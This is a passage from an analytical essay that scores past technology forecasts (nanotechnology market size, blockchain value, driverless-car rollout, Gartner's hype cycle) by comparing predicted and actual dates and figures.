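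The programme's officials were closer to Smalley, whom they had consulted as an expert. Roco recalled in 2007 that they had to overcome first scepticism about "pseudoscientific" claims, then worries about grey goo. The market forecasts did not cover Drexler's machines. Nanowerk pointed out in *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* (2007) that they included only "evolutionary" nanotechnology, meaning better versions of existing products, because nobody could put a value on building things atom by atom. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, reprinted this distinction with approval in *Realism on the size of nanotechnology market*.

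So a reader in 2001 could combine the promise of one technology with the sales forecast for another. Predictions about molecular manufacturing can't be scored unless they give a date. IEEE Spectrum's *Does Hype Surrounding Nanotechnology Even Matter* joked that molecular manufacturing was always ten years away.

Officials kept a milder version of the idea and gave it dates. The National Research Council describes Roco's four generations of products: coatings and other passive materials from 2001, active devices from about 2005, three-dimensional systems from about 2010, and, around 2015, systems of molecules in which each molecule has its own structure and role. The forecast seems easier to test than a revenue figure, but its wording is loose. The particles in some COVID-19 vaccines contain four kinds of fat molecule with different jobs. If they count as the fourth generation, it arrived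 in 2020, a delay ratio of 1.6 measured from 2006. If the fourth generation means molecular machines, nothing on sale clearly qualifies and the ratio is at least 2.2.

*National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco, 2023) reports a similar sequence happening roughly on schedule, with molecular systems after 2015. But it describes the topics of scientific papers, whereas the forecast was about products.

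### How to count to a trillion

In February 2014 the National Science Foundation announced that worldwide revenue from "nano-enabled" products had passed $1 trillion in 2013, two years ahead of the forecast. Lab Manager's *Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology Now Available* gives revenue of $339 billion in 2010 and $731 billion in 2012. Bergeson & Campbell's *NSF Announces Availability of Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology* (2014) notes that the foundation and the programme's coordination office paid for the study, which Lux carried out.

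Lux divided the industry into three stages. Nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotubes, go into intermediate goods, such as coatings and memory chips, and these go into finished products. A Lux diagram in the papers of the Senate Commerce Committee lists cars, clothing, aeroplanes, computers and processed food as finished products. Lux counted the full price of each product, so a car with one part containing nanoparticles added its entire price to the total.

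The total may also count some value more than once. According to Energy Daily, Lux's forecast for 2014 consisted of $13 billion of nanomaterials, $742 billion of intermediate goods and $1.8 trillion of finished products, which add up to the $2.6 trillion headline figure. The value of a nanoparticle sold to a paint maker, whose paint a car maker then bought, would appear in all three categories. Lux's 2004 report also gave a figure without this problem, $920 billion of value added, but the larger number got the attention.

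The next table compares the foundation's forecast of $1 trillion with three measures for about the same time. The first is total product value, which Roco puts at $1.19 trillion for 2013. The second is the price premium, the extra that buyers pay for a product with nanotechnology over a comparable one without it. Lux put this at 11% on average, according to UPI (2006). At that rate, only $11 of the price of a $111 product counts, so the premium on $1.19 trillion of sales is about $118 billion. The third measure, from BCC Research, a rival of Lux, counts only nanomaterials, nanoscale devices and the tools for making them. Coresight Research (2015) reports BCC's forecast of $64.2 billion for 2019 after growth of 19.8% a year, which implies $26 billion in 2014.

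| What the analyst counts | Value | Share of the $1 trillion forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Full price of the products, 2013 | $1,190 billion | 119% |
| Price premium, 2013 | $118 billion | 12% |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices, 2014 | $26 billion | 2.6% |

Measured by total product value, the forecast came true in 2013, a delay ratio of 0.9. By BCC's measure, it was too high by a factor of 38. Even if BCC's market kept growing by 19.8% a year, it wouldn't reach $1 trillion until 2035, a ratio of 2.4. Roco and Bainbridge wrote "affected by", so BCC's measure is not a fair test of their forecast, but many people who quoted the $1 trillion figure left those words out.

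A 2005 MIT Technology Review article shows the same split. It reported that nanotechnology was already a $10 billion market that should triple by 2008, and that more than $100 billion of products would involve it by then. Lux counted $147 billion of products in 2007, so the larger forecast came true early. But PCI Magazine's *Study Forecasts High Growth for Global Nanotechnology Market* (2008) gives BCC's figure for 2007 as $11.6 billion. If BCC was measuring the same $10 billion market, it had still not tripled by 2014, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is at least 3.

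### Critics and forecasters

In 2007 Nanowerk, a news site that covers the field, criticised market forecasts for counting the full price of any product that contained nanomaterial. It quoted Cientifica's admission that a drug costing $100 a dose would count in full even if it contained 10 cents of nanomaterial, which overstates the nanomaterial a thousandfold. Nanowerk compared this with colour pigments, which had sales of about $2 billion to $3 billion a year in the United States. Nobody added up the price of every painted or printed object to get a "pigment-enabled" market, but Nanowerk argued that analysts would do so if the particles became small enough. It worried that people read only the headline figure, and that companies used it to tell investors that 0.1% of the market would be worth $1 billion.

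Other critics had mixed interests. Tim Harper, who ran Cientifica, mocked Lux's $2.6 trillion estimate in *Oh My God! It's Huge!!*, but by 2007 his firm was forecasting $2.95 trillion for 2015. The National Science Foundation itself paid for some of the scrutiny. It gave a grant for research on the field's social effects to a University of South Carolina team that included David Berube, whose 2006 book *Nano-Hype* examined how people were promoting nanotechnology. The National Research Council's reviewers were more restrained, but they wrote that they could not verify the basis of Lux's estimates.

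Matthew Nordan of Lux defended the method in Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers*, saying that the economic impact comes from how people use the materials, not from sales of the materials themselves. IEEE Spectrum's *Sales Figures for Nanomaterials Constitute Just One Economic Metric of Nanotechnology* sides with him against Nanowerk. His point is reasonable, since the price of silicon is a poor measure of the importance of microchips, and nanoparticles contribute far more than 10 cents of value to a drug that works only because they carry it.

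The reply shows that BCC's figure understates impact, but it doesn't justify counting the full price, since buyers would have paid most of it for a product without nanoparticles. The premium is the closest of the three measures to impact, and neither side was promoting the figure it gives. The premium still leaves out some benefits to buyers that sellers can't charge for.

In his 2023 review, Roco offers another defence, arguing that experts can judge what fraction of an industry's output depends on nanotechnology more reliably than anyone can add up the sales of individual factories. He concedes that the value of nanoscale components is difficult to separate from that of the devices containing them. He counts only the first device or system that needs the component to be competitive, which is narrower than counting a whole car for one part, so it is hard to know whether he and Lux were measuring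 the same thing.

### Moving the boundary

Estimates of the nanotechnology market depend heavily on whether they include computer chips. In 2004 Lux separated "established" nanotechnologies, which included microchips with features smaller than 100 nanometres, from "emerging" ones. The two categories had combined sales of $158 billion that year, 92% of which came from established nanotechnologies. Roco's 2023 review includes such chips as an example of nanotechnology's spread through industry and puts their 2020 sales at about $350 billion. Cientifica's forecast for 2015 was $1.5 trillion without semiconductors and $2.95 trillion with them.

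Around 2000, chip makers' smallest features were about 180 nanometres, and they were going to shrink below 100 nanometres regardless of any advance in nanotechnology. The National Academies' *Implications of Emerging Micro- and Nanotechnologies* (2002) quotes the industry's 2001 plan, which projected transistor channels of roughly 9 nanometres by 2016. Anyone who counted chips with features under 100 nanometres as nanotechnology could therefore forecast a huge market by extending Moore's law, without knowing anything about nanotubes. By that definition, shrinking a chip's features from 110 nanometres to 90 adds all of its sales to the nanotechnology market, though the customer may hardly notice the change.

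The historical figures have similar problems. Roco gives world revenue of $30 billion in 2000, but Lux put emerging nanotechnology below $13 billion in 2004, after four years of supposedly rapid growth. Lux and Roco must have counted different products. Roco's figures imply growth of 53% a year from 2010 to 2013 and only 14% a year from then until 2020. Sales may have surged in the earlier period, or analysts may have started counting more products. His employment figures don't show which happened, because he still derives them from revenue.

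BCC also had to decide what to include. According to PR Newswire's *Nanotechnology*, BCC left out carbon black and activated carbon, old materials made in such large quantities that they would have dominated the total. The exclusion makes sense for a firm whose clients want to know about new products, but counting the old materials would have made the market look much larger.

### Scoring the forecasts

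The foundation's forecast can't be shown to have been either accurate or too early, because it was met on one defensible count and missed by a wide margin on others. Its defenders can point to the 2013 total, and critics who say it failed have to use a measure that Roco never promised. The same problem affects any forecast whose main term people define differently, such as "artificial general intelligence".

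Lux's forecasts are easier to judge because the firm later compiled the actual figures itself. The table uses the total product values reported by Roco, with steady growth assumed between his figures for 2013 and 2020.

| Forecast | Year revenue reached it | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, 2001: $1 trillion by 2015 | 2013 | 0.9 |
| Lux, 2004: $2.6 trillion in 2014 | about 2019 | 1.5 |
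| Lux, by 2007: $1.5 trillion in 2010 | about 2015 | 2.7 |
| Lux, 2008: $3.1 trillion in 2015 | after 2020 | more than 1.7 |
| Lux, 2009: $2.5 trillion in 2015 | about 2019 | 1.7 |

All four Lux forecasts were too early, even on a generous count. A broad definition of nanotechnology raises reported revenue and so lowers the delay ratio, so a stricter count would probably give higher ratios. Failure on the generous count is therefore much better evidence than success on it. The result could be weaker if the later totals left out materials and intermediate goods. The fair comparison for 2014 would then be Lux's forecast of $1.8 trillion for finished products, which revenue reached in about 2017, a delay ratio of 1.3.

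The recession partly excuses Lux's error. It led Lux to cut its 2015 forecast by 21%, to $2.5 trillion. Again assuming steady growth, revenue in 2015 was about $1.55 trillion, so even the reduced forecast was about 60% too high.

Forecasts on the narrow measure also improved after the boom. In 2008 BCC Research expected $27 billion by 2013, and the market as BCC measured it was still slightly smaller than that in 2014. BCC's *Nanotechnology* (2010) forecast just over $26 billion for 2015, which the market reached about a year early. Two forecasts from one firm are weak evidence, but Forrester's forecasts of online sales changed in the same direction after 2000.

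### Chips, coatings and vaccines

Nanotechnology did become useful, usually under other names. In his review, Roco estimates that by 2020 it was involved in about half of American catalyst revenue, half of pharmaceutical revenue and around 40% of aircraft composites. Coatings, the first products on his list of generations, were among the first to sell. The most striking success was the messenger RNA vaccine. Its genetic instructions break down quickly in the body and do not easily enter cells, so the makers enclose them in lipid nanoparticles, tiny capsules of fat. Roco records that in 2010 such treatments used nanotechnology only in early trials, and that in 2020 all messenger RNA vaccines used it.

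These products make it harder to say what the programme achieved, because people think of vaccines as medicine and phone chips as electronics. A 2016 National Academies review found that even the government's nanotechnology spending was hard to determine when agencies classified the work as something else. If a technology loses its label as it spreads, people may overlook its long-run effects, and officials defending the budget may credit the programme with effects that would have happened anyway.

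Lux's forecasts support the first half of Amara's law. The foundation's forecast had a longer horizon, and the evidence isn't enough to show whether it was too early. In 2003, Gartner estimated that nanotechnology would take 10 to 20 years to mature, which was at least a longer timeline than Lux's.

The evidence for the second half of Amara's law is weaker. In *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, Roco (2003) argued that early estimates had badly undervalued the long-run benefits of information technology, and that the same could happen on an even larger scale with nanotechnology. He chose one of the most successful technologies of the century as his comparison, which is survivorship bias. His own figures don't show an underestimate so far. Growth from $30 billion in 2000 to the forecast $1 trillion in 2015 is 26% a year. At that rate the 2020 figure would have been $3.2 trillion,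 slightly above Roco's estimate of about $3 trillion for that year.

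## Blockchain and driverless-car forecasts of the 2010s

Forecasts of driverless cars are easier to score than forecasts of nanotechnology revenue, because anyone can recognise a car with nobody at the wheel. Blockchain forecasts are somewhere in between in difficulty. A blockchain is a record of transactions copied across many computers so that no single owner can quietly change it. The first, which records who owns the digital currency bitcoin, has run since 2009.

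The World Economic Forum's survey *Deep Shift* (2015) covers blockchain and driverless cars and gives the dates by which people in the technology industry expected 21 specific changes.

### What 816 executives and experts expected

In March 2015 the Forum collected 816 responses from executives and experts in information and communications technology. For each change, which the Forum called a "tipping point", respondents chose a date range, from "it has already happened" to more than 20 years away, or answered "never". The Forum published the share who expected each change within ten years and the average expected year. The average leaves out everyone who answered "never", so it makes the group look more optimistic than it was.

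Three of the tipping points concern blockchain or driverless cars.

| Tipping point | Expected it by 2025 | Average year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars equal 10% of all cars on US roads | 78.2% | 2026 | About 0.004% in late 2026 |
| A government collects tax via a blockchain for the first time | 73.1% | 2023 | 2018, on a loose reading |
| 10% of world GDP is stored on blockchain technology | 57.9% | 2027 | Under 3% at the end of 2025, on a generous reading |

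Eight of the 21 tipping points were first occurrences, such as the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver. The other 13 required wide use, such as 3D printers making 5% of consumer products. Something has to happen once before it can become common, so wide use should have looked less likely within ten years. But on average, 79% of respondents expected each wide-use change by 2025, compared with 74% for each first occurrence. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different technologies, though it fits Brooks's view that people underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept.

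A cryptocurrency boom can't explain the respondents' optimism about blockchain. In March 2015 bitcoin cost about $270, roughly three-quarters below its 2013 peak, and the rush of money into blockchain companies came two years later. Respondents were just as hopeful about internet-connected reading glasses. Much of this optimism looks ordinary for people who work in technology.

### Ten per cent of world output

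The tipping point on world GDP (gross domestic product) is badly worded, because GDP is a year's output and can't be stored. The closest sensible reading is that assets recorded on blockchains would be worth 10% of one year's GDP. World GDP was about $117 trillion in 2025, so the threshold is $11.7 trillion. The table shows how close three different totals came to it.

| What counts | Approximate value, late 2025 | Share of world GDP |
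|---|---|---|
| All cryptocurrencies, at market prices | $3 trillion | 2.6% |
| Stablecoins only | $300 billion | 0.26% |
| Tokenised conventional assets | $20 billion to $35 billion | 0.02% to 0.03% |

Even at their peak in October 2025, cryptocurrencies were worth less than 4% of world output. More than half of the respondents expected 10% of world output by 2025, so the delay ratio for the median answer is at least 1.1. That minimum is a poor measure of how far off the forecast was, because the deadline has just passed.

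The total value of all cryptocurrencies mostly measures price, which can double in a year even if nobody finds a new use for them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls that bitcoin reached $14,377 on the last day of 2017. He thought the price was pure speculation because people weren't using bitcoin for its original purpose, and he almost published a date by which it would fall to $200. He held back because a market that made no sense to him might continue to make no sense. By the end of 2025, the price was about six times its level at the end of 2017. He could have been right that few people used bitcoin for payments and still lost badly by betting against its price.

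The total value of stablecoins is closer to a measure of use. Stablecoins are tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, nearly always US dollars, and backs with reserves such as Treasury bills. Their total value rose from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to $300 billion in October 2025. Traders use many of them to move between cryptocurrencies, but people also use them to send money abroad or to hold dollars in countries with unstable currencies. The Forum's list of blockchain's likely benefits covered better property records, self-executing contracts and access to finance in poor countries, but not digital dollars. Forecasters in the internet boom had similarly failed to predict the form online business would take.

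Tokenised assets are conventional assets, such as shares in a fund of Treasury bills, whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. They are the closest of the three to what respondents probably had in mind, since the idea was that existing wealth would move onto blockchains. In 2025 they equalled about 0.025% of world output, the share that the Forum gave for bitcoin in 2015. The Forum's figure was too high, because it put bitcoin's total value at $20 billion, while 14 million coins at $270 each come to less than $4 billion.

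The forecast about tax did slightly better. In November 2018 Ohio began letting businesses pay their taxes in bitcoin, which an outside company converted into dollars for the state. Ohio ended the scheme within a year, after fewer than ten companies had used it. If the scheme counts as fulfilling the forecast, it came five years before the average forecast, a delay ratio of 0.4. But the Forum also had in mind a more ambitious tax built into the blockchain itself, such as a small charge on every transaction, which Ohio's scheme did not include.

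### Gartner's three trillion dollars

The most quoted forecast for business use came from Gartner. Unlock Blockchain (2017) reported in October that the firm expected blockchain to produce $176 billion of business value by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030. That would require growth of 78% a year from 2025 to 2030.

"Business value" is even harder to count than nanotechnology revenue. Connolly's *Early blockchain success will be limited* lists the sources Gartner recognised, including extra revenue, lower costs and capital that firms no longer need to tie up. Most of these would appear only in a company's internal accounts, and nobody adds them up.

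The visible revenue from blockchain falls well short of the $176 billion that Gartner forecast. Stablecoin issuers would earn $12 billion a year if the reserves behind $300 billion of stablecoins returned 4%. Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, had revenue of about $6.6 billion in 2024. Together these are roughly a tenth of the forecast. Other exchanges would add more, though Gartner probably didn't mean to include fees from speculation. The rest would have to be savings inside companies. Outsiders can't see those savings, so the forecast can't be scored with any confidence, but it was probably too early.

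Gartner's own forecasts for 2025 don't agree. In July 2019 Gartner (2019) repeated the figure of $176 billion by 2025. In October Gartner (2019) announced that blockchain would generate $3.1 trillion by 2030, "half of it by 2025", or about $1.55 trillion, nearly nine times the July figure. Gartner may have used different definitions in the two announcements, but a company planning its budget could not have known which forecast to use.

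Gartner's analysts were much more cautious in their comments than in their headline numbers. In the 2017 report, one analyst said he hadn't yet seen a successful use of blockchain in cross-border payments, and that a bank should ask whether replacing its existing system would bring any benefit. Connolly reports Gartner's view that a trial project has no business value until it becomes a working system, and that the benefits would come late. In slides presented at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, Gartner (2019) forecast "irrational exuberance" and few successes from 2018 to 2021, many successful models from 2022 to 2026, and large gains across the world economy from 2027 to 2030.

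### Two projects that closed in 2022

In December 2017 the Australian Securities Exchange decided to replace the system that settles its share trades with one built on a distributed ledger, a shared record such as a blockchain. It planned to switch in about 2021. After several postponements and an outside review that found serious problems with the design, the exchange cancelled the project in November 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. The next year it chose a conventional replacement.

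In the same month, IBM and the shipping company Maersk announced that they would close TradeLens. They had started it in 2018 so that shippers, ports and customs offices could share documents about each container. Some of Maersk's biggest competitors had joined, but Maersk said the industry as a whole had not cooperated fully and the platform had not become commercially viable.

The two projects failed for different reasons. The Australian project had trouble with the software itself. TradeLens worked, but shipping lines, ports and officials could have shared the same documents through an ordinary database if they had trusted whoever ran it. The blockchain was supposed to make that trust unnecessary, but companies still had to agree on who controlled the platform, change their routines and persuade their partners to do the same. In Greenstein's terms, the friction was in the organisations,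 and few of them stood to gain much by removing it.

Two famous failures are a biased sample, and some financial firms do use distributed ledgers for ordinary business. In late 2025 Broadridge, a company that processes trades for banks, was handling more than $300 billion a day of short-term loans secured by bonds through its ledger platform. The same money may pass through several times a week, so the daily total overstates the amount of money involved. Still, large firms are using the platform for real business, in a narrow market where a few institutions already deal with one another constantly.

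### The trough as an excuse

The cryptocurrency critic David Gerard thinks promoters used the hype cycle to excuse failure. When a blockchain project was cancelled, they could say that the technology was in the cycle's trough and that productive use would follow, and so treat the cancellation as a sign of progress.

Gartner came close to this position. BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry, quotes the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan as saying that the hype had faded and blockchain was now "a gradual evolution with incremental improvement". The same page repeats the forecast of more than $3 trillion by 2030, which implies growth of 78% a year, unusually fast for a gradual evolution. Litan's description fits what happened far better than the forecast does. Gartner had also kept the forecast almost unchanged since 2017 while evidence about early projects came in. Forrester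 did revise its forecasts of online shopping, though in the wrong direction until 2000.

Gerard's objection doesn't show that a technology in a slump will stay there, since driverless cars slumped at about the same time and later recovered.

### What car companies promised

Between 2015 and 2017, car and taxi companies competed to name early dates for driverless cars. In January 2016, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote that in about two years owners in Los Angeles would be able to summon their car from New York. That August, Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals that a ride service would be using in 2021. A month later, Lyft's president expected driverless cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years. In November 2017, General Motors said it would launch a large-scale driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019.

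How many years too early these forecasts were depends on whether we compare them with the first service or with the wide use that the companies described. In October 2020, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened the first taxi service to carry paying members of the public with nobody at the wheel. It operated in the suburbs of Phoenix. The table counts whole calendar years and gives a minimum where the event had not happened by the end of 2026.

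| Forecast | Date given | Delay ratio for the first paid driverless service, by any company | Delay ratio for the forecast as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2016 | 2018 | 2.0 | at least 5.0 |
| Ford, 2016 | 2021 | 0.8 | at least 2.0 |
| Lyft, 2016 | 2021 | 0.8 | at least 2.0 |
| GM, 2017 | 2019 | 1.5 | at least 4.5 |

The median is a little over 1 for the first service and more than 3 for the forecasts as stated. People who expected a driverless taxi to exist somewhere by about 2020 were right, but quiet suburbs with wide streets were an easy place to start. If the test is a service in a dense city, the median rises to about 1.9, because GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022.

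The forecasts of wide use failed in different ways. Ford closed the company developing its system in 2022. Cruise got its cars onto the streets, but in late 2023 one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. GM suspended the service and disbanded it in December 2024. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat.

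These four companies are not a random sample. Brooks charts a larger set, 20 predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and he counts none as fulfilled. His standard is strict, because he thinks the executives were promising cars that needed no human help, and Waymo's cars can still call on remote staff.

At least one forecaster, Gartner, became more cautious about autonomous vehicles while the excitement was growing. In 2015 it put them at the peak of its hype cycle, the best-known publication about technology hype, and expected them to reach the plateau in five to ten years. In 2016 it lengthened the estimate to more than ten years. The plateau begins at about 30% adoption, which autonomous vehicles have not reached, so the first estimate has failed, with a delay ratio of at least 1.1 against ten years and 2.2 against five. The second estimate has held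 so far.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every January until 2050. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, says he was reacting to "an immense amount of hype", including the belief that truck drivers' jobs were about to disappear. For most events he gave the earliest year they could happen.

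| Prediction | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise and then Waymo ran services in San Francisco, but Brooks doesn't accept them as driverless |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, over wider areas | 2025 | Waymo reached 10 cities in early 2026 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
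| A service with any pick-up and drop-off point in a major US city | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looked like this by 2024 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | No city has done so |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks concludes that his predictions "held up pretty well" and that he was slightly too optimistic. His record is good, particularly for the ten cities, which came one year after his earliest date. But a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 can fail only if the event comes sooner, and it is still correct if the event never happens. Kott and Perconti's rule for military forecasts had the opposite weakness. Brooks can be shown to have expected an event too soon only where he also gave a latest date. For the ban on human drivers he gave 2031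 as the latest date, and he now thinks that prediction is in grave danger of being wrong.

His most severely tested prediction was that driverless taxis would not let riders choose their own stops before 2032. In his January 2025 review, he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years ahead of his date, which would give a delay ratio of 0.4 or less. He still doesn't count the prediction as a miss, partly because remote staff help the cars and because Waymo sometimes drops him away from his house.

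In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 update, Brooks uses a looser definition for a different prediction. He counts services with remote operators when he judges whether driverless taxis will reach 50 cities by the end of 2027. He thinks they won't, and he is probably right. If he applied the same definition to his prediction about free choice of stops, only his complaint about where the cars stop would still support it.

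Brooks wrote that companies don't publish how often remote staff help their driverless cars, but that people believe it is every few miles. California's regulator now collects figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote team helped its cars 161,824 times in the state from July to September 2026, over 33.3 million miles. That is about once every 206 miles, or four times per hundred rides. The regulator's category may leave out brief requests that a car sends without stopping, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. Still, the reported rate is evidence against the claim that these cars need constant supervision.

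### Robotaxis in late 2026

In the slump after Cruise's collapse, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said sceptics had been "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, and Waymo kept running. Four months after the column appeared, Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week. By March 2026 it was providing 500,000, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a tenfold rise in 22 months, or a doubling about every seven months.

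Waymo also expanded from five American cities at the end of 2025 to ten by March 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports 15 by the end of October, with 15 more planned. Brooks had expected Waymo to finish 2026 with ten. Waymo would still have to more than triple its October total to reach 50 cities by the end of 2027.

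Growth has slowed since the spring. Hubbard finds that California had about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the April peak. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months after a series of safety incidents, and rides fell over the summer. The cars also drove nearly 48% of their California miles without a rider from July to September, up from 41% in the previous quarter.

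Brooks wrote in January that the only American companies that mattered in driverless cars were Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. Tesla's registered fleet in Texas has since grown from 42 vehicles in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found that Tesla had 1,302 registered vehicles on 11 November and Waymo 1,297. Registration doesn't show whether a car is in service, how many rides it gives, or whether an employee sits inside. Brooks's dismissal of Tesla looks weaker than it did in January, but registrations alone can't show whether he was wrong.

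The service is not yet a proven business. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion from July to September 2026 on revenue of $372 million, Hong reports, though some of that loss came from the division's other ventures and some from expansion. Investors still valued Waymo at $126 billion in February. Companies have also started in easy places. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas who studies the subject, told Texas Public Radio that companies began in Austin because the state has permissive rules and the city is friendly to new technology. Waymo's northernmost service is in Denver.

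### How far from one car in ten

The Forum's respondents expected, on average, that 10% of American cars would be driverless by 2026. Brooks's figures imply about 260 million cars in the country, so the forecast amounted to 26 million driverless cars. Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles at the end of 2025 and has since added hundreds in Texas. Including Tesla and Zoox, a generous total for late 2026 would be 10,000, or 0.004% of the fleet. By that estimate, the forecast was 2,600 times too high.

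Its delay ratio so far is only 1.0 because the average forecast date has just arrived, so a projection gives a better idea of the eventual error. If the number of driverless cars doubled every year from 10,000, it would reach 26 million in about 11 years, around 2038, for a ratio of 2.1. If it grew by 50% a year, as Waymo's rides in California did, it would take 19 years and the ratio would be 2.8. Both calculations assume steady growth over a 2,600-fold increase, which is rare for a technology.

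Counting cars understates the use of robotaxis, because a taxi drives much further in a day than a private car. Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles a quarter, so Waymo's 33.3 million miles were about 0.04% of the total, ten times robotaxis' share of cars nationally. Waymo's cars had no passengers for nearly half of those miles. By either measure, driverless cars have barely begun to affect American transport.

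Waymo's early plans allow a more direct check. In March 2018 it announced that up to 20,000 Jaguar cars would join its fleet in the first two years of production, potentially enough for a million trips a day. Production was due to start in 2020, which implies a target date of 2022. In early 2026 Waymo provided about 71,000 paid rides a day, so the delay ratio was already at least 2.0, even though Waymo knew more about driverless cars than any other company and was forecasting only its own service. Rides have grown faster than the fleet, so a lack of cars may not be the only reason for the shortfall.

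UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, from December 2026, still lists more than 500,000 rides a week as Waymo's latest national figure. In 2025, Waymo provided 15 million rides, about 0.1% of the roughly 13.5 billion trips Uber completed worldwide.

### Late capability and missing uses

The two technologies disappointed people for different reasons. Driverless cars couldn't do what the companies had promised. Once Waymo's cars could carry passengers through a city without a driver, people paid for the rides, because they already paid for taxis. Blockchain worked from the start, and bitcoin had been recording transactions for six years when the Forum ran its survey, but people had no reason to move property records, shipping documents and share trades onto it.

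Driverless cars were delayed first by the time engineers took to solve a known problem, and then by how fast companies can build fleets and get permission to run them. For most business uses of blockchain, waiting longer may not help, because the technology could already do the job and companies chose other ways of doing it. In the terms of the S-curve example, driverless cars look like a technology with a late midpoint, while business blockchains look like one with a low ceiling. Stablecoins follow their own curve, and a single "blockchain" forecast that combines them with company ledgers and speculative coins hides this.

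Nobody yet knows how widely driverless cars will be used. Snow, the cost of remote staff, miles driven without passengers or public anger over blocked streets could confine them to taxi fleets in warm cities. If so, the Forum's respondents will have been wrong about how widely the cars would be used, as well as when.

At the end of 2022 both technologies were in a slump, and the hype cycle would have put them at much the same point. An observer would have learned more by asking Fosdick's old question, whether the seller can name customers for whom the product works. Waymo could point to paying passengers in Phoenix, and stablecoin issuers to well over $100 billion of tokens in circulation, while Maersk and IBM had just announced that TradeLens was not viable. But the question would have misled an observer about Cruise, which also had paying passengers but no longer ran a robotaxi service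 two years later.

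## Studies that compare many technologies, 2010 to 2024

Driverless taxis recovered from their slump and most business blockchains did not, but two cases are too few to estimate how often technologies recover. That requires a long list of technologies and a record of what happened to each. Gartner's charts supplied the first such list.

### Forty-six energy technologies

Because Gartner redraws its charts every year, a reader can compare successive editions to see whether technologies move along the curve in the order the model predicts. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, did this with Gartner's 2003 to 2009 reports for energy and utility companies, which covered 46 technologies. They then looked more closely at three of them, tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. For each one they compared the chart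 with the number of news articles, a measure of visibility, and the number of internet searches, a measure of users' interest.

Steinert and Leifer strongly criticised Gartner's approach to the hype cycle. According to the 2003 guide to the model, analysts placed technologies on the curve by discussion, without a formula. Steinert and Leifer recommended that Gartner adopt a mathematical model, so that each technology's position would be calculated from figures other people could check.

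Seven years of reports is a short record for energy technologies. Gartner allowed 10 to 20 years for technologies that need new infrastructure, so many of the 46 could not have completed the curve by 2009 even if the model was right. The reports can show technologies moving in the wrong order or disappearing, but not that they will never reach the plateau.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and described inconsistencies in the firm's reports. Martin Steinert also worked on the earlier study, so this one isn't a fully independent check on it. The paper suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within the ordinary life cycle of a technology, without assuming that the hype cycle is correct. An analyst could then record a peak with no recovery, or steady growth with no peak, as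 a normal result, though both are exceptions in Gartner's model.

In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), van Lente, Spitters and Peine compared three hypes in detail: telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy, and high-temperature superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance at very cold temperatures that are easier to reach than those earlier superconductors needed. They concluded that hype patterns "vary a lot". In their view, how well a field copes with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect each other.

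Gene therapy may have recovered from a major setback partly because its general goal kept its appeal. In 1999 a volunteer named Jesse Gelsinger died in an American trial, and regulators stopped several other trials. But doctors and patients still wanted a way to treat inherited diseases at their source, and researchers kept working towards one. European regulators approved a gene therapy in 2012, and American regulators approved one for an inherited disease in 2017.

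All three of these cases were hypes to begin with, so they show how hypes differ but not how often new technologies go through one.

### Two counts of Gartner's yearly charts

Gartner's best-known chart covers emerging technologies in every industry. In 2016 Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, looked for a review of how the old charts had turned out, found none, and wrote his own. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) contains the opening of his article, which reviews the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming became so common that people no longer remark on it. Emergent computing disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed almost mature in 1995 but took decades longer.

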